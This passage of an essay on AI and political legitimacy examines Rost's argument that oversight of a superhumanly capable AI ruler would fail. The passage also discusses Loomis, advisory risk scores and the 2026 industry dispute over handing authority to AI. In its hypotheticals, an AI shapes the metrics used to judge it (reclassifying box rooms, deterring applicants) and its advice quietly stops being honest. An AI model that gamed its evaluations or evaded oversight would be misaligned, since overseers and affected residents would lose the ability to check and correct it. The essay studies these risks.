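*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) also objects that a language model bears no moral responsibility for its output, whereas people can hold a judge morally accountable for misapplying a principle because the principle is supposed to mean something to her. In the housing city, residents can blame the council for adopting the AI, but that is a weaker safeguard if the council can't tell the AI's good decisions from its bad ones.

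### Rost's argument about comparable minds

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Rawls expects citizens to be able to follow the reasons officials give them. Raz expects them to be able to find out whether an authority serves them well. Philip Pettit holds that people are free only if nobody has an uncontrolled power to interfere with them, so they must be able to recognise arbitrary interference and contest it. These philosophers had no reason to state the assumption, since every ruler they knew of was human.

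To test it, Rost imagines an AI far more capable than any person or institution, with authority over one limited field, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. Human institutions can override or dissolve the AI, and they must periodically renew its mandate. He even assumes the AI sincerely tries to fulfil that mandate.

He thinks the arrangement would still fail in four ways. The AI's mandate would tend to spread, because it would do neighbouring jobs better than people too, and a great deal would depend on a single system. Better institutional design might fix those two problems. But citizens would also be unable to assess the AI's reasons and would have no effective control over something so much more capable than they are. He thinks the last two failures call for new political theory.

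Rost's claim about reasons depends on distinguishing opacity from incomprehensibility. A system is opaque if people lack access to its reasoning or the tools to interpret it. It is incomprehensible if human minds couldn't follow the reasoning even with complete access. COMPAS, the risk score that American courts have used, is opaque because its developer keeps the details secret, but it is a simple statistical model. A judge's 200-page opinion is difficult, but a diligent reader can understand it because she and the judge have the same kind of mind. Better tools may remove opacity, and Rost counts only incomprehensibility as a structural failure of legitimacy.

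If no human could understand the AI's reasoning, its decisions could not satisfy even a fairly relaxed version of public reason. Badano and Bonotti ask only that a normal person could have trained to judge the evidence, and here no training would be enough. The case for having citizens judge the certifiers instead would also be weaker, because even the most honest and skilful board could report only on how the AI behaved, without understanding why.

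A superintelligent ruler would not necessarily be incomprehensible. Rost expects it to be because he thinks its advantage would come from mental operations that people can't perform. But an AI could outperform people by reading every file, remembering all of it and working a thousand times faster, while using steps that a person could check one at a time. People can also have excellent reason to trust a result without understanding how it was found, as when a computer confirms a formal proof that no mathematician has read to the end. However, few questions of government have answers that can be confirmed this way, and no program can confirm, for example, that overcrowding matters more than ten years of waiting.

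He also considers the objection that he built his conclusion into his premises by applying democratic standards to a ruler he had defined as beyond its citizens' understanding. He replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions, since central banks largely satisfy accountability while algorithmic sentencing partly fails on legitimacy. This shows that some institutions can meet the standards, at least in part, but the objection was specifically about superintelligent rule. His better reply is to state the standards' democratic commitments openly and ask, for each failure, whether the AI ruler or the theory is at fault. Read that way, his argument leaves open whether such rule could be legitimate, but anyone who defends such rule needs a standard other than public reason.

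### Why the checks might fail together

A central bank publishes its minutes and explains itself to legislators, and politicians can replace its leaders. Rost points out that one of these checks can be weak without weakening the others. If the minutes are uninformative, legislators may still question the bank sharply, and its governor may still lose the job.

He argues that with a far more capable ruler, all these checks would depend on the overseers' ability to evaluate its performance. Without that ability, they can't learn much from the published records, tell a good answer from an evasive one, or know when to use their power to replace the ruler.

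Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three checks misses one serious abuse in ten. If they fail independently, all three miss the same abuse only once in 1,000 cases. Now suppose that the overseers cannot understand 8 per cent of abuses, so every check misses those, and that each check misses about 2 per cent of the rest. All three now miss the same abuse in about 80 of 1,000 cases. An inspector who examined the checks one at a time would not notice the difference, because each still misses about one abuse in ten.

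Rost suggests that several AIs with different objectives might check one another. That could restore some independence if separate companies built them from different data, but when the AIs disagreed, people would still have to decide which one to believe.

### *State v. Loomis* and the line between advising and deciding

A city could also try to stay in control by having the AI advise and a person decide. The Wisconsin Supreme Court took this approach in *State v. Loomis* (2016), after Eric Loomis objected that a judge had considered his COMPAS score when sentencing him.

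*How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) quotes the court's conclusion that considering a risk score at sentencing doesn't violate a defendant's right to due process if judges observe certain limits. A report containing a score must warn the judge that the developer won't disclose how the tool weighs its factors and that nobody has completed a study validating it for Wisconsin's population. It must also warn that some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately classifies minority offenders as high-risk, and that such tools need constant monitoring.

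The court also found that Loomis could verify his own answers to the questionnaire. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that he couldn't examine how much each answer had affected his score, because the weighting was a trade secret. Similarly, the housing applicant might be able to check that her form listed the right number of bedrooms but not whether the number mattered.

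*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) raises a more basic problem with the court's reasoning. The court upheld the sentence on the ground that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score, but it also hoped that scores would lead to better outcomes. Scores can do that only by changing some sentences, and if they do, defendants have a reason to care how good the algorithm is, regardless of who signs the order.

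People don't seem to use such advice well. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which Green and Chen gave participants pretrial case files with and without a risk score. The score didn't make decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity because participants anchored on the number. Stevenson found that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a tool's recommendations and then drifted back. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, concludes that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges may have kept control of today's tools partly by giving them little weight, which is different from evaluating them well.

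Rost thinks the line between advising and deciding can hold while the gap in ability is modest, because judges can still exercise independent judgement. A simple calculation supports him. Suppose a judge answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80 per cent of the time, and her AI adviser makes its mistakes independently of hers. If the AI is right 75 per cent of the time, it is right in about 43 per cent of their disagreements, so she is better off trusting her own answer. If the AI is right 99 per cent of the time, it is right in about 96 per cent of their disagreements. A conscientious judge who knew this would stop overruling it, and the AI would in effect be deciding. She would then struggle to notice if its advice stopped being honest.

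The calculation assumes that she can't tell which disagreements are the exceptions, but sometimes she can. *Man and machine* points out that judges may draw on details of a case that an algorithm never receives. The line can also hold where people disagree about values, since accuracy doesn't determine how much weight a council should give to a year of waiting. On questions of fact, a formal power to overrule a far better adviser would protect the applicant only against mistakes obvious enough for an official to notice.

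### Judging the ruler by its results

Citizens who can't follow an AI's reasoning might still judge its results. Raz's service conception allows this, since it requires only that people can tell whether an authority helps them. Rost considers it the most promising route to legitimacy for an AI ruler. People already evaluate central banks and public health authorities this way, even though those bodies change the conditions under which people judge them.

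He sees two difficulties if the ruler is far more capable than its subjects. The ruler may change so much that nobody can say what would have happened without it, and it can anticipate and shape the measures people use to assess it. Suppose the housing AI reports after three years that severe need has fallen by 20 per cent. It may have housed the right families, or it may have started counting box rooms as bedrooms or made applying so tedious that the worst-off families gave up.

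The city could reduce both problems. It could have inspectors measure need independently and visit families who never applied. It could also pick 40 of the 400 homes at random each year, allot them by the old formula, and compare how the two groups of families fare. Residents could understand that comparison without knowing anything about the AI, though with so few homes it might take many years to reveal a modest difference. A country can't run such a comparison for a decision it makes once, such as whether to sign a peace treaty.

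Rost also fears a regress, because people need good measures to evaluate the AI, but perhaps only the AI can judge whether a measure captures what they value. This seems overstated for housing, since families know whether their flat is damp and whether their children have room to sleep. The regress is more worrying for slow or widely spread harms, such as the city gradually losing the skills it would need to run its housing office without the AI. Rost suggests limiting such an AI to governing areas where people can assess outcomes, which is sensible but would exclude much of what governments do.

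### The dispute among AI leaders in November 2026

In November 2026, AI companies argued publicly about handing decisions to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 25 November, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI, which far surpasses human intelligence. On this view, once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over authority becomes irrational or even unethical. Mills also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that people will want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

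Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports his view that gains in efficiency or security never justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, he called letting AI govern "a terrible idea" but distinguished this from letting it complete tasks, and had mixed views on AI driving cars, designing cancer drugs or writing software from start to finish. Axios told Newsweek that it stood by its reporting.

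Executives at rival companies argued for human control. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

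Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will replace people as the driving force in society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that, in the lecture he adapted for *The Silent Consensus* (2026), he said people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they agree it is good. If he is right, the consensus doesn't help make rule by AI legitimate, because predicting that AI will gain power doesn't give it a right to that power.

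On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It warned that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Rost similarly finds that the problem remains when the AI is aligned.

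Amodei and his critics all reject government by AI, so the executives' stated positions are closer than the argument suggested. But Amodei's distinction between tasks and governing doesn't settle a case like the housing agency's. Ranking 9,000 households by a formula the council wrote looks like a task, while writing the formula looks like governing. The housing AI does both, and much of the formula consists of small choices that no council would think to make.

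### Limits of tools and limits of minds

Rost accepts that if opacity turns out to be the obstacle, the failure of public reason will depend on current technology and won't require new theory. He notes that researchers can now extract individual features from commercial models but can't yet use them to explain the models' decisions. He also notes that weaker supervisors can partly oversee stronger models. Neither finding shows whether the limit people meet will be opacity or something else.

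Researchers could plant errors in the decisions of a series of AIs, each more capable than the last, and ask human reviewers to find them. The reviewers would have full access to each system, the best available tools and plenty of time. If they found 90 per cent of the errors in the weakest AI's decisions and, as the tools improved, 90 per cent in the strongest AI's too, the tools would have been what limited them. If they found only 30 per cent in the strongest AI's decisions, and better tools, more training and larger teams made no difference, the limit would more likely be the human mind, though researchers could never be certain because someone might later invent a better tool.

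A different experiment would test Rost's assumption that an AI's advantage depends on reasoning people can't follow. Researchers could require an AI to act only on reasoning that people can check step by step, and compare its decisions with those of an unrestricted version on questions whose answers later become clear. They would also have to confirm that the written steps produced the decisions. If the restricted AI did just as well, governments could require reasoning that people can follow without losing accuracy. If the restriction lowered accuracy from 99 to 93 per cent, citizens would have to decide whether being able to check the reasoning was worth six more mistakes in every hundred decisions.
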